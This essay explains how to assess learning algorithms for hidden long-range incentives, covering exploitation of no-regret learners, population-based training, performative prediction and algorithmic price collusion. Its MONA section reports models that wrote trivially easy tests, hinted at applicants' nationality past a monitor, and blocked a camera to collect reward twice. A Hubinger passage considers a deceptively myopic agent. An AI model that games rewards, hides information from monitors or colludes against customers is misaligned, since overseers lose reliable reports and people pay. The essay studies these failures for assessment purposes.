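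Under mild conditions, the opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, without announcing anything. The opponent adjusts the chosen strategy slightly so that the desired reply is clearly the best one, then plays that adjusted strategy in every round. Other replies add to the learner's regret, so the learner can use them in only a small share of the rounds.

An opponent can do even better against many common algorithms. The following game is adapted from Deng and colleagues. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

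| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 points. If the opponent plays Down half the time or less, no reply gives the opponent more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

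Suppose the learner is Hedge with η = 0.1, and the opponent plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. At the halfway point, Hedge's totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left then loses a point each round and falls below Right after 500 rounds. Middle gains a point each round but catches up with Right only at the end. Hedge therefore plays Right for about 4,500 rounds, and the opponent collects 2 points in each of them. The opponent finishes with about 8,800 points.

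Hedge finishes with about −5, and the best fixed actions would have earned 0, so its external regret is only about 5. Deng and colleagues explain that the learner's totals are a state the opponent can steer. The same trick works on any "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total is far below the highest. Common versions of Hedge, Exp3 and follow the perturbed leader are all mean-based.

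*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a more realistic case, in which a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose valuation changes. Suppose the item is worth $25 to the buyer half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. A fixed price of $25, $50 or $100 then brings in $25 per round on average, or $30,000 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead lets the buyer either bid $100 or stay out. For the first 600 rounds a bid of $100 wins the item for free, and after that it costs the full $100.

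The buyer uses a mean-based learner and keeps separate totals for each valuation. When the item is worth $50, bidding gains $50 each time in the first half and loses $50 each time in the second, so the total for bidding stays positive until the end. When the item is worth $25, the early gains last for another 200 rounds. The buyer keeps overpaying because bidding used to be profitable. The seller earns $40,000 and, with more bidding options, could earn almost $60,000, the full value of the items to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers.

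This auction is unnatural, as Braverman and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the buyer being willing to bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still earn more than with the best fixed price but usually cannot take the full value.

### Swap regret as a defence

Swap regret is the most that the learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each of its actions and using it wherever that action appeared:

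Swap regret = max_φ Σ r(φ(a(t)), t) − Σ r(a(t), t)

Here φ maps each action to a replacement, which may be the same action. In the game above, Hedge would have earned about 4,400 more points if it had played Middle every time it played Right. Its swap regret is therefore about 4,400, even though its external regret is 5.

A learner with low swap regret would have escaped the trap. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains, such a learner in effect keeps a separate account for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. Once it starts playing Right, the account for Right soon shows that Middle is doing better, because that account excludes the 5,000 points that Middle lost earlier.

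Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot earn meaningfully more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with low swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be nearly the best reply to the opponent's average play there, because otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The opponent could therefore have done about as well in that group by committing to that average. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner that does not keep its swap regret low, there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value.

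Low external regret is enough to prevent the exploit if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors.

This protection can slow the learner down, though. A standard way to get low swap regret is to run a separate no-regret learner for each action, which means twenty learners for the headphone program. Xu and colleagues found that the combined learner adapts more slowly and often earns less, because the separate learners share the feedback. In a coordination game where each player preferred a different outcome, an ordinary learner averaged 0.70 per round, while one with low swap regret averaged 0.36. The gap almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues raised the slower learner's learning rate.

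Swap regret also keeps the opponent's moves fixed, so constant defection against tit-for-tat has a swap regret of zero. This is useful for someone who wants a bounded service, because low swap regret makes a learner harder to exploit in a two-player game without giving it a reason to influence its opponent.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to games with several learners. Even the opponent's basic advantage can disappear. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the opponent earns less than the Stackelberg value. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove that the owner of an online marketplace may be able to manipulate sellers who use learning algorithms as a group, even if every seller has low swap regret.

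Collina and colleagues design a set of algorithms to work together, so that the owner gains nothing by changing strategy over time. The algorithms must calculate a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take too long to be practical in large games. The researchers also prove that no set of fast algorithms can give this protection in all games unless there is a fast randomized way to find Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. A vendor's claim that its program cannot be manipulated may therefore hold when one program faces one opponent but fail once several shops install it.

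### Owners who give their learners false goals

The learner's owner can also exploit its failure to anticipate reactions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), people enter their payoffs into regret-minimizing programs that then play on their behalf, and they sometimes do better by entering false payoffs.

In one example, Ann and Bob each have a program that chooses heads or tails. Ann's payoff is 2 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and −1 if they differ. Bob's payoff is −1 if the choices match, 3 if he has heads and Ann has tails, and 1 if he has tails and Ann has heads. When Ann and Bob both enter their true payoffs, Bob's program plays heads 40% of the time in the long run and Ann earns an average of 1/5 per round.

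Ann now tells her program that matching on heads pays only 1. The program plays heads less often at first, and Bob's program responds by playing heads more often. On average, Bob's program now plays heads half the time, while Ann's still plays heads two-thirds of the time. Ann's true average payoff rises to 1/3. Her program did not plan this, and it would have earned her less if she had given it her true payoffs.

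Bob can do the same. If only he misreports, his average rises from 1/3 to 2/5. When both owners choose their false reports as well as possible, they earn the same in this game as if both had been honest. In some other games, false reports by both sides can lead to a cooperative outcome that honest reports would not reach.

Kolumbus and Nisan say that the programs have no "theory of mind", meaning an understanding of how others think and react, so a person who wants to influence the other program has to supply it. Someone who tested only Ann's program for goal-directedness would correctly find that it pursues the payoffs she entered, but would be wrong about the purpose of the whole arrangement, because Ann looks further ahead than the program and gave it a false goal to serve her real one. An assessor should therefore ask how the owner chose the reward, as well as what the reward is.

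Camara, Hartline and Johnsen point out a similar gap between owner and learner in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*. They write that assuming low external or swap regret treats agents as sophisticated but "not aware that their true objective is policy regret". For the headphone program, that true objective belongs to the shop, which cares about all the money it makes, including what depends on the rival's reactions.

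### Partial agency

*Partial Agency*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes partial agents, which pursue a result through only some of their influence, from full agents, which would use every available channel. A player's strategy can affect its payoff directly, and also indirectly, by changing what other players do once they come to expect that strategy. A learner that takes only the direct effect into account is a partial agent. Hedge fits this description in the prisoner's dilemma, where it optimizes its move against the opponent's moves without accounting for how it affects them.

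Demski noted that partial agency seems odd at first, because a selection process that rewards success should favour systems that find extra ways to succeed. He tentatively suggests that learning produces partial agency by default because of how it assigns credit. Suppose a neural network learns to answer a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer now would make the next question easier. The part of the network that gives the worse answer is penalized for it, but every part that can answer the easier question shares the benefit. Demski compares those other parts to parasites. Over time, they tend to displace the part that gave the worse answer.

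The same thing happens inside Hedge when it plays against tit-for-tat. Cooperating in one round makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next. But in that round Hedge adds 3 points to the total for cooperation and 5 to the total for defection, so most of the benefit of the earlier cooperation goes to defection, which would not have produced it. The block learner avoids this by counting both an action's losses and its gains over the same ten rounds. Demski makes a similar exception for reinforcement learning, which explicitly tracks how actions help later on.

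Wei Dai objected that a system might ignore later rounds and still cheat in the present one. If training gave it the goal of minimizing the number in the computer's memory that records its error, it might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite that number. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, thought this unlikely because training would tend to produce simpler goals. Dai answered that with enough varied training, the simpler goals might score worse. Demski accepted that a short horizon does not rule out this kind of cheating.

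Hubinger raised a different objection, that a full agent could look myopic during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is being deceptive. The algorithm for full agency might also be simpler, and so easier for training to find. Demski agreed about simplicity but replied that if training penalizes manipulation, manipulators should still lose eventually, although they might be common before then. This is not very reassuring to someone who has to use the system in the meantime.

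Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best performers from a population, would favour systems that make future tasks easier. The commenter later withdrew the argument. If the whole population faces the easier tasks, the systems that made them easier gain no advantage over the others.

Shah agreed that learning algorithms often leave out the influence of one piece of data on the next. But he objected that if a trained system can reason and is really trying to maximize some simple function of the world's history, it can work out that it is neglecting useful channels of influence and start using them. He also expected that most restrictions of this kind would handicap a powerful system too much or fail to work. Demski replied that he was describing what training rewards while the rules stay intact, and that he did not claim to have ruled out a system clever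 enough to change them.

Hedge cannot reason about its own update rule, so an assessor can determine its horizon from the rule alone. For a trained neural network, the update rule shows only which behaviour training reinforced, so an assessor also has to test whether the network acts on consequences that were not counted in training.

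## Check for outer loops that reward long-range influence

Suppose someone runs Hedge against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds at several learning rates and keeps the setting that earned the most. With η = 0.1, Hedge soon learns to defect and earns slightly under 120 points. With η = 0.001, it barely learns, so it goes on cooperating in nearly half the rounds and tit-for-tat copies it. Hedge then earns about 223 points, so they keep the second setting. Hedge's update rule doesn't account for tit-for-tat's reactions at either setting, but the totals used to choose between the settings reflect their effects.

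The tuning here is an outer loop, and Hedge's round-by-round update is the inner loop. An outer loop that scores long-run results can favour learners whose behaviour improves later results, even if those learners do no planning. An assessor who reads only the update rule would miss this.

### Incentives that a learner may or may not pick up

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the founding experiments on this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like. It can also do so by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which its owner probably did not intend.

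They describe an incentive for some behaviour in four ways:

- It is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is hidden from a learner that would not.
- The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way.

A learner playing against tit-for-tat has an incentive to cooperate, but that incentive is hidden from Hedge, which credits each move only with the current round's reward. A behaviour can still occur when the incentive for it is hidden. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change its users' tastes may still change them by accident.

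### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tasks, which they call unit tests, where a learner can improve its later results by doing worse now. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the current round's expected squared error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Raising the second prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's.

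The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current round's reward by 1/2 and reduces the next round's reward by 1. The past self in effect plays tit-for-tat. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's discount rate to zero, so later rewards did not count in its updates. Such a learner should defect, and a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

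### Adding population-based training

The outer loop in the main experiments was population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed interval, it does the following:

1. Score every learner.
2. Replace the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both what they have learned and their settings.
3. Make small random changes to the settings, such as the learning rate.

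The plain learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, although the inner loop and the reward were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the larger ones failed more often because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also increased failures by giving the outer loop more chances to copy.

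The payoffs explain why it copied cooperators. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability q in every round. Its expected reward in any one round is then:

q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

The first term comes from having cooperated in the previous round, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. The inner loop responds only to the second term, so it pushes q down. The outer loop compares total rewards, which rise with q, so it selects for learners that cooperate more.

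An outer loop can reward long-range influence even if it scores only a single round. Population-based training produced cooperation with an interval of one, when its scoring period was no longer than the learner's own. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defection, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it over another learner. By the third round both defectors are earning −1/2, less than the cooperators, and the outer loop begins to replace them.

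To separate the possible causes, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the last T rounds. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than one, so a longer scoring period can cause cooperation by itself.

The experimenters also tested Q-learning without any outer loop. With a discount rate of zero, Q-learning averages the rewards from each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. A learner that tends to repeat itself often defects just after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and often cooperates just after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This can keep the two averages about equal, even though defecting would give a higher reward in any given round. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds, but the experimenters had given the learner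 one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and had it begin as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others.

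In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

It did not work in their simulated news recommender. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing users an article at the top increased their type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. The outer loop scored 20 recommenders on accuracy every ten rounds.

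Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also made the users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred rounds. Faster learning alone might cause faster drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those with the outer loop shifted their users less than the plain ones did when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was higher.

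Context swapping had little effect on this drift, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best recommendations for one user base may be wrong for another. A retailer that rotated its pricing learners among different cities would have the same problem.

The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase how much a recommender changes people when such changes are possible. It cannot show how much real recommenders change people, because its designers wrote the changes into the rules.

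### Predictors that change what they predict

Some predictions affect their own accuracy. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this example and distinguish two standards for a model in such a situation. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using model θ, and let the loss measure its errors:

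Stable: θ has the lowest average loss on D(θ), the data it produced itself.

Optimal: no other model θ′ would have a lower average loss on its own data, D(θ′).

A stable model scores best on the data it has produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model. But a different model might have produced data that was easier to predict.

One of their examples, a biased coin, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point.

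| Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

A company that starts with a forecast of 70% and repeatedly retrains on the latest results will move to 75%, then 76.25%, and settle at about 76.7%. This forecast is correct, but the optimal forecast is 90%, ten points above the event's resulting 80% chance. Overstating the chance helps because it makes the event more likely, and an event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 76.7% chance.

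Ordinary regret does not reward the exaggeration. If the true chance is 80% in every round, the best fixed forecast in hindsight is 80%, so a forecaster that predicts 90% accumulates regret of 0.01 per round. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. However people react to the predictions, a random mixture of all the models a no-regret learner has used is stable to within the learner's average regret. A stable forecaster can still influence the world, as the 76.7% forecast does, but minimizing regret gives it no reason to seek more influence.

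Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, instead compare the learner with the optimal model on the data that model would have produced. They call this measure performative regret, and it is closely related to policy regret. By this measure, the accurate 76.7% forecast accumulates about 0.009 of regret every round, while the exaggerated forecast has none. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that methods that only reach stable points generally fail to keep performative regret low. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) defines both kinds of regret for a world that also changes for reasons unrelated to the predictions, so the choice of comparator matters there too.

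A learner with low performative regret therefore has to steer people when steering reduces its loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, divide the improvement from a new model into learning, which is how much better the model fits the existing data, and steering, which is how much the loss changes because the model changes the data. Moving from 76.7% to 90% worsens the fit to the existing data by 0.018, but the change in the data reduces the loss by 0.027.

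An outer loop can reward steering even if no one adopts performative regret. Suppose the company gives the 76.7% forecaster and the 90% forecaster separate groups of users and keeps whichever has the smaller error. With enough users, it will keep the one that exaggerates. A comparison on old data would pick the accurate forecaster, because neither forecaster could affect the true chance in those data.

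A predictor can gain from steering only if it has enough influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the average amount by which a firm's choice of algorithm can change the people it deals with. A firm with no performative power can improve only by learning. In one simple model of competition, firms offering interchangeable services have no performative power, even when there are only two of them.

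### Retraining on a real video platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment on a large short-video platform. To reduce late-night viewing, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week of the campaign. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

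Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to retraining. In their account, the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and after retraining on it, the recommender showed these users more related videos. The platform's logs fit this explanation.

This is good evidence that automated retraining can make the effects of a one-week change last, and even reverse the change's purpose. It is weaker evidence for the problem Krueger and colleagues studied, because the experiment doesn't show that any outer loop had favoured recommenders for making users easier to predict. Luo and colleagues think the recommender discovered preferences that users already had.

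### Training that is short-sighted on purpose

Training a language model also selects behaviour by its results, so developers can try to limit what the training rewards. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a model to improve only the score of its present step. An overseer adds foresight to that score by judging how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

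In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. When it was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credited the test-writing step with the later score for the code, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured scores were high, but its code did badly on independent tests. A second model, trained one step at a time with the same feedback, had lower measured scores but wrote better code.

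In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

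The protection failed when the score for a step depended on what happened later. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision and scored the summary by the result. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. An assessor therefore has to check how far in the future the events that affect a step's score can be, as well as how many steps' scores the training algorithm adds together.

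In the third experiment, a model in a grid world could block a camera and then collect its reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's released data that ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and MONA with none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge steps from examples. The best run with the learned overseer also had no cheating, but the model did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs were far shorter than the originals, so the model had probably not learned enough either to do the task or to cheat.

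Short-sighted training also does not prevent one-step cheating, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. It gives up useful long-range strategies that no overseer would recognize, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems. Nobody has tested most methods of limiting optimization on frontier systems, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short-sighted training as a notable exception.

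MONA's results with language models support the central idea of the 2020 experiments, because changing only the period over which training assigned credit changed which strategies the models learned. The result about population-based training still rests on toy tasks. Neither MONA nor the video-platform experiment repeats it, so it can't be used to estimate how often commercial systems would fail.

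### List every process that scores the learner

An assessor should list every process that can select, tune, retrain or replace the learner, and note the period over which each one scores results. The list should include decisions made by people. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, points out that developers also select behaviour when they test a model and decide whether to release or retrain it.

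For the headphone program, the list might look like this:

| Process | What it changes | What it scores | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3's update | The weights on twenty prices | Profit at the price charged | One hour |
| Nightly tuning script | The exploration rate γ | The day's profit | One day |
| Manager program | Which pricing learner stays in use | Total profit | One year |
| Shop owner | Which vendor supplies the software | Profit over the contract | Three years |

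The longest period that any score covers is the horizon that selection can favour. Here that is three years, although Exp3's own horizon is one hour. If a score includes a forecast or simulation of later results, its period should include the time that the forecast or simulation covers.

The longest period is a working estimate and can be too short. Population-based training favoured cooperation even when it scored single rounds, because each learner was still affected by its own earlier moves. The assessor should therefore also note whether a learner stays in the market it has influenced. If the nightly script compares programs that have each faced the same rival for months, one day's profit already reflects how each program has treated that rival.

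However, a learner may not pursue an incentive that the outer loop reveals. It may lack the capacity or the data, another incentive may be stronger, or chance may decide the outcome. In the tit-for-tat example, tuning the learning rate raised Hedge's total to about 223, but no learning rate would make it cooperate every time and earn 300. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about language models, many of which probably finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them.

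The number of candidates and the frequency of selection therefore matter as well as the length of the scoring period. An owner who compares two vendors once every three years is unlikely to find a program that has learned to manage its rival. A manager program that copies the best of a thousand learners every night is much more likely to find one, even though its scoring period is far shorter.

The assessor can test for this by running the learner in a simulated market where an early sacrifice brings a later gain, first without the outer loop and then with it. If the selected learners make the sacrifice more often, the outer loop has revealed the incentive. The simulation should be simple enough for a learner to find the opportunity easily, as in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. Otherwise, the learner may pass only because it was not capable of finding the opportunity.

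## Check what the actions can reach: the case of automated pricing

Suppose three companies run Exp3 with identical settings. A newspaper uses it to choose among twenty headlines, an advertiser among twenty auction bids, and a chain of filling stations among twenty fuel prices. All three programs store twenty weights and update them in the same way, so an assessor who looked only at the update rule and the state would write the same report for each. But a bad headline wastes a minute of a reader's time and a bad bid mostly costs the advertiser its own money, while a high fuel price makes every driver who needs to fill up pay more.

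The programs differ in action scope, the part of the world that a learner's available actions can affect. Drexler lists scope of action among the normal limits on a task, along with purpose, resources and permissible side effects. For example, software for a self-driving car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

A program that chooses from a short list of actions can still have large effects. The headline program could lead a newspaper to mislead its readers if misleading headlines get more clicks. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report describes the worry that AI services will be better at meeting measurable targets, such as clicks and profits, than vague ones, such as giving readers something of value.

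Pricing is a good test of how much harm a narrow learner can do. People often worry that AI agents will cooperate with each other against people's interests, and two pricing programs that keep prices high would be a simple example.

### Drexler's argument about collusion

Drexler wants to use several highly capable question-answering systems to check each other's answers, and he responds to the objection that they might collude to deceive people. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions and can see what the others do, and hardest among many different systems that each make a single decision in private. He also thinks designers would naturally use "fixed (hence memory-free) system instantiations", which respond to each problem without knowing what happened before. Such a system cannot bargain with a partner or adapt to one.

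The headphone market closely matches his list of conditions that help collusion. It has two sellers, who may have bought the same software. They set new prices every hour, and each can see the other's prices. The program also keeps learning. One condition favours customers, though, because a single seller who keeps undercutting is enough to end the collusion.

A fixed system can also have memory. Even if its rule never changes, a program can read the rival's last price and respond to it without storing it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

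### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market, each setting one firm's price. A unit cost 1 to make. If each firm had chosen its best price given the other's, both would have charged about 1.47, the competitive price. The price that maximized their combined profit was a little over 1.9. The programs chose from 15 prices that covered slightly more than the range between these two.

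Each program could see both firms' prices from the previous round. That gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program stored a number for each price in each situation, or 3,375 numbers in all. After every round it updated one of them:

New Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in s′]

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price the program just charged, and s′ is the new pair. In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight δ on the next round was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then less and less often. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

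Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means competitive profits, and 100% means the two firms earn as much as a monopolist would. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates and ran each one 1,000 times. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination.

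High prices alone do not show how the programs kept them up, so the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to around 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

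Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that both charge 1.78 earn about 0.323 each per round. A firm that drops to 1.58 for one round earns about 0.355. In the next round both charge about 1.55 and earn about 0.254, so in the first round of the price war the firm loses more than twice what it gained from the cut. The update rule passes this loss back to the entry for cutting the price, and the program learns not to cut.

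After small forced price cuts, both programs briefly set prices even lower than the forced price. A system that simply drifted back to its usual price would not do this, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the response as punishment. The program that punished the cut had by then settled on a strategy, so it is an example of a nearly fixed system that still reacts to the past.

Memory and foresight both mattered. Programs with no record of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from about 85% to 16%, and up to 12 points of the remaining 16% could come from the gaps between the available prices. The gain rose a little again at even lower values of δ, and the researchers attribute this to a change in how fast the programs learned. For these programs, the earlier checks on state and horizon would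 have identified the risk.

Adding competitors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. With two firms, it was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

The main reason for doubt is how long the programs took to settle. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds, or 97 years of hourly pricing. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. But the strategy would then depend on how closely the simulated rival resembled the real one. Calvano and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and leave the time scale open.

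### Why these are not no-regret learners

Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the best policy if it explores enough and the rules of its environment stay the same. A rival that is also learning changes the environment, so Calvano and colleagues could not know in advance whether their programs would settle on a stable policy.

A no-regret guarantee has to hold against any opponent, and Q-learning has no such guarantee once its random exploration has faded. The program then always picks the price with the highest entry for the current situation, so its actions are predictable. An opponent who can predict every action can force high regret, as the opponent who saw each draw in rock-paper-scissors did. No deterministic learner can therefore be a no-regret learner, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* proves.

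The programs' regret was also high against the rival they actually faced. Suppose both charge 1.78 every round. Against a rival charging 1.78, a constant price of 1.62 would have earned about 10% more, so each program's external regret grows by about 0.03 per round. The learner that cooperated with tit-for-tat was in the same situation when it earned 300 points with an external regret of 200. A program with low external regret would have started undercutting its rival, and the high prices would have collapsed.

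It is tempting to conclude that customers are safe if a shop uses a no-regret learner, but this is wrong.

### High prices without any threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other responds to it. In a version with simple numbers, one customer arrives each round and buys from the cheaper seller, at any price up to $100 above cost. Each seller chooses a profit margin in whole dollars, from $1 to $100, and they split the sale if they tie. Whenever both margins are high, each seller would earn more by going just below the other, so the competitive margin is no more than $2.

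Now suppose the second seller picks a margin at random in every round, with all hundred equally likely. The learner's best constant margin is $50, which wins about half the time and earns about $25 per round. Since the learner has low regret, it must settle near that margin. The random seller wins when it draws a lower margin, and it earns about $12.50 per round. The customer pays an average of $38 above cost.

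The random seller can't threaten anybody, because it never reacts to what the learner does. It can also do much better without reacting. Suppose it draws its margin at random so that the chance of drawing at least $p is 36/p, for every p from $36 to $100. Any margin the learner chooses in that range then earns about $36 on average, because a higher margin wins proportionately less often. A tiny adjustment to these odds makes a margin close to $100 the learner's best choice. The learner moves there, and the random seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower margin.

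| The learner's competitor | Average margin the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Another learner of a common type, such as Hedge | A few dollars at most, in the long run |
| A seller who picks margins uniformly at random | About $38 |
| A seller who uses the best fixed odds | About $73 |

The first two sellers in the table need no knowledge of the learner, and the third needs very little. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up far above the competitive level with any no-regret learner, as long as the other seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The $73 comes from their numerical calculations, and the minimum they prove is much lower.

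Both sellers gain from the arrangement, and customers pay for it through higher prices. If the second seller makes good money, it must often be charging high prices, which the learner could have undercut with a constant price. Low regret means the learner earns nearly as much as it would have with that constant price. So neither owner has much reason to complain or change software.

This is a problem for Drexler's suggestion, because the second seller is the kind of fixed, memory-free system he recommends, yet prices rise because it shares a market with a learner. His conditions work against the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed, which depends on seeing past prices, but they do not prevent high prices that arise without punishment.

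One limit of the model is that its customer always buys unless both prices exceed $100, whereas real customers would often leave sooner. Another is that the learner has full information, because it can see its competitor's price and work out what every other price would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues do extend the result to a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some of the customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price.

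The reassuring result in the first row of the table also needs caution. The proof that two learners like Hedge reach competitive prices only bounds the time this takes by a number of rounds that grows as k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. With twenty prices, that is more than 10⁷⁸ rounds. Two such programs would probably reach competitive prices much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would do so in a practical amount of time. Some other no-regret algorithms could settle on high prices even when both sellers use them.

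### When bad learning looks like collusion

Programs can also keep prices high because they have failed to learn that a price cut would raise profit. Suppose two shops use identical programs that always try the same price in the same hour. A pair of headphones costs each shop $50, and each hour 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices match. At $98, each shop earns $2,400 an hour. At $90, each earns $2,000, so both programs rate $98 as the better price. A shop that charged $90 while the other charged $98 would have earned $4,000, but neither program gets data on this case because their prices always match.

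Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe earlier research that found this effect with identical, deterministic algorithms. Exp3 normally prevents the effect because it chooses at random. But the effect could return if two shops bought the same program from one vendor and both copies used the same random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices.

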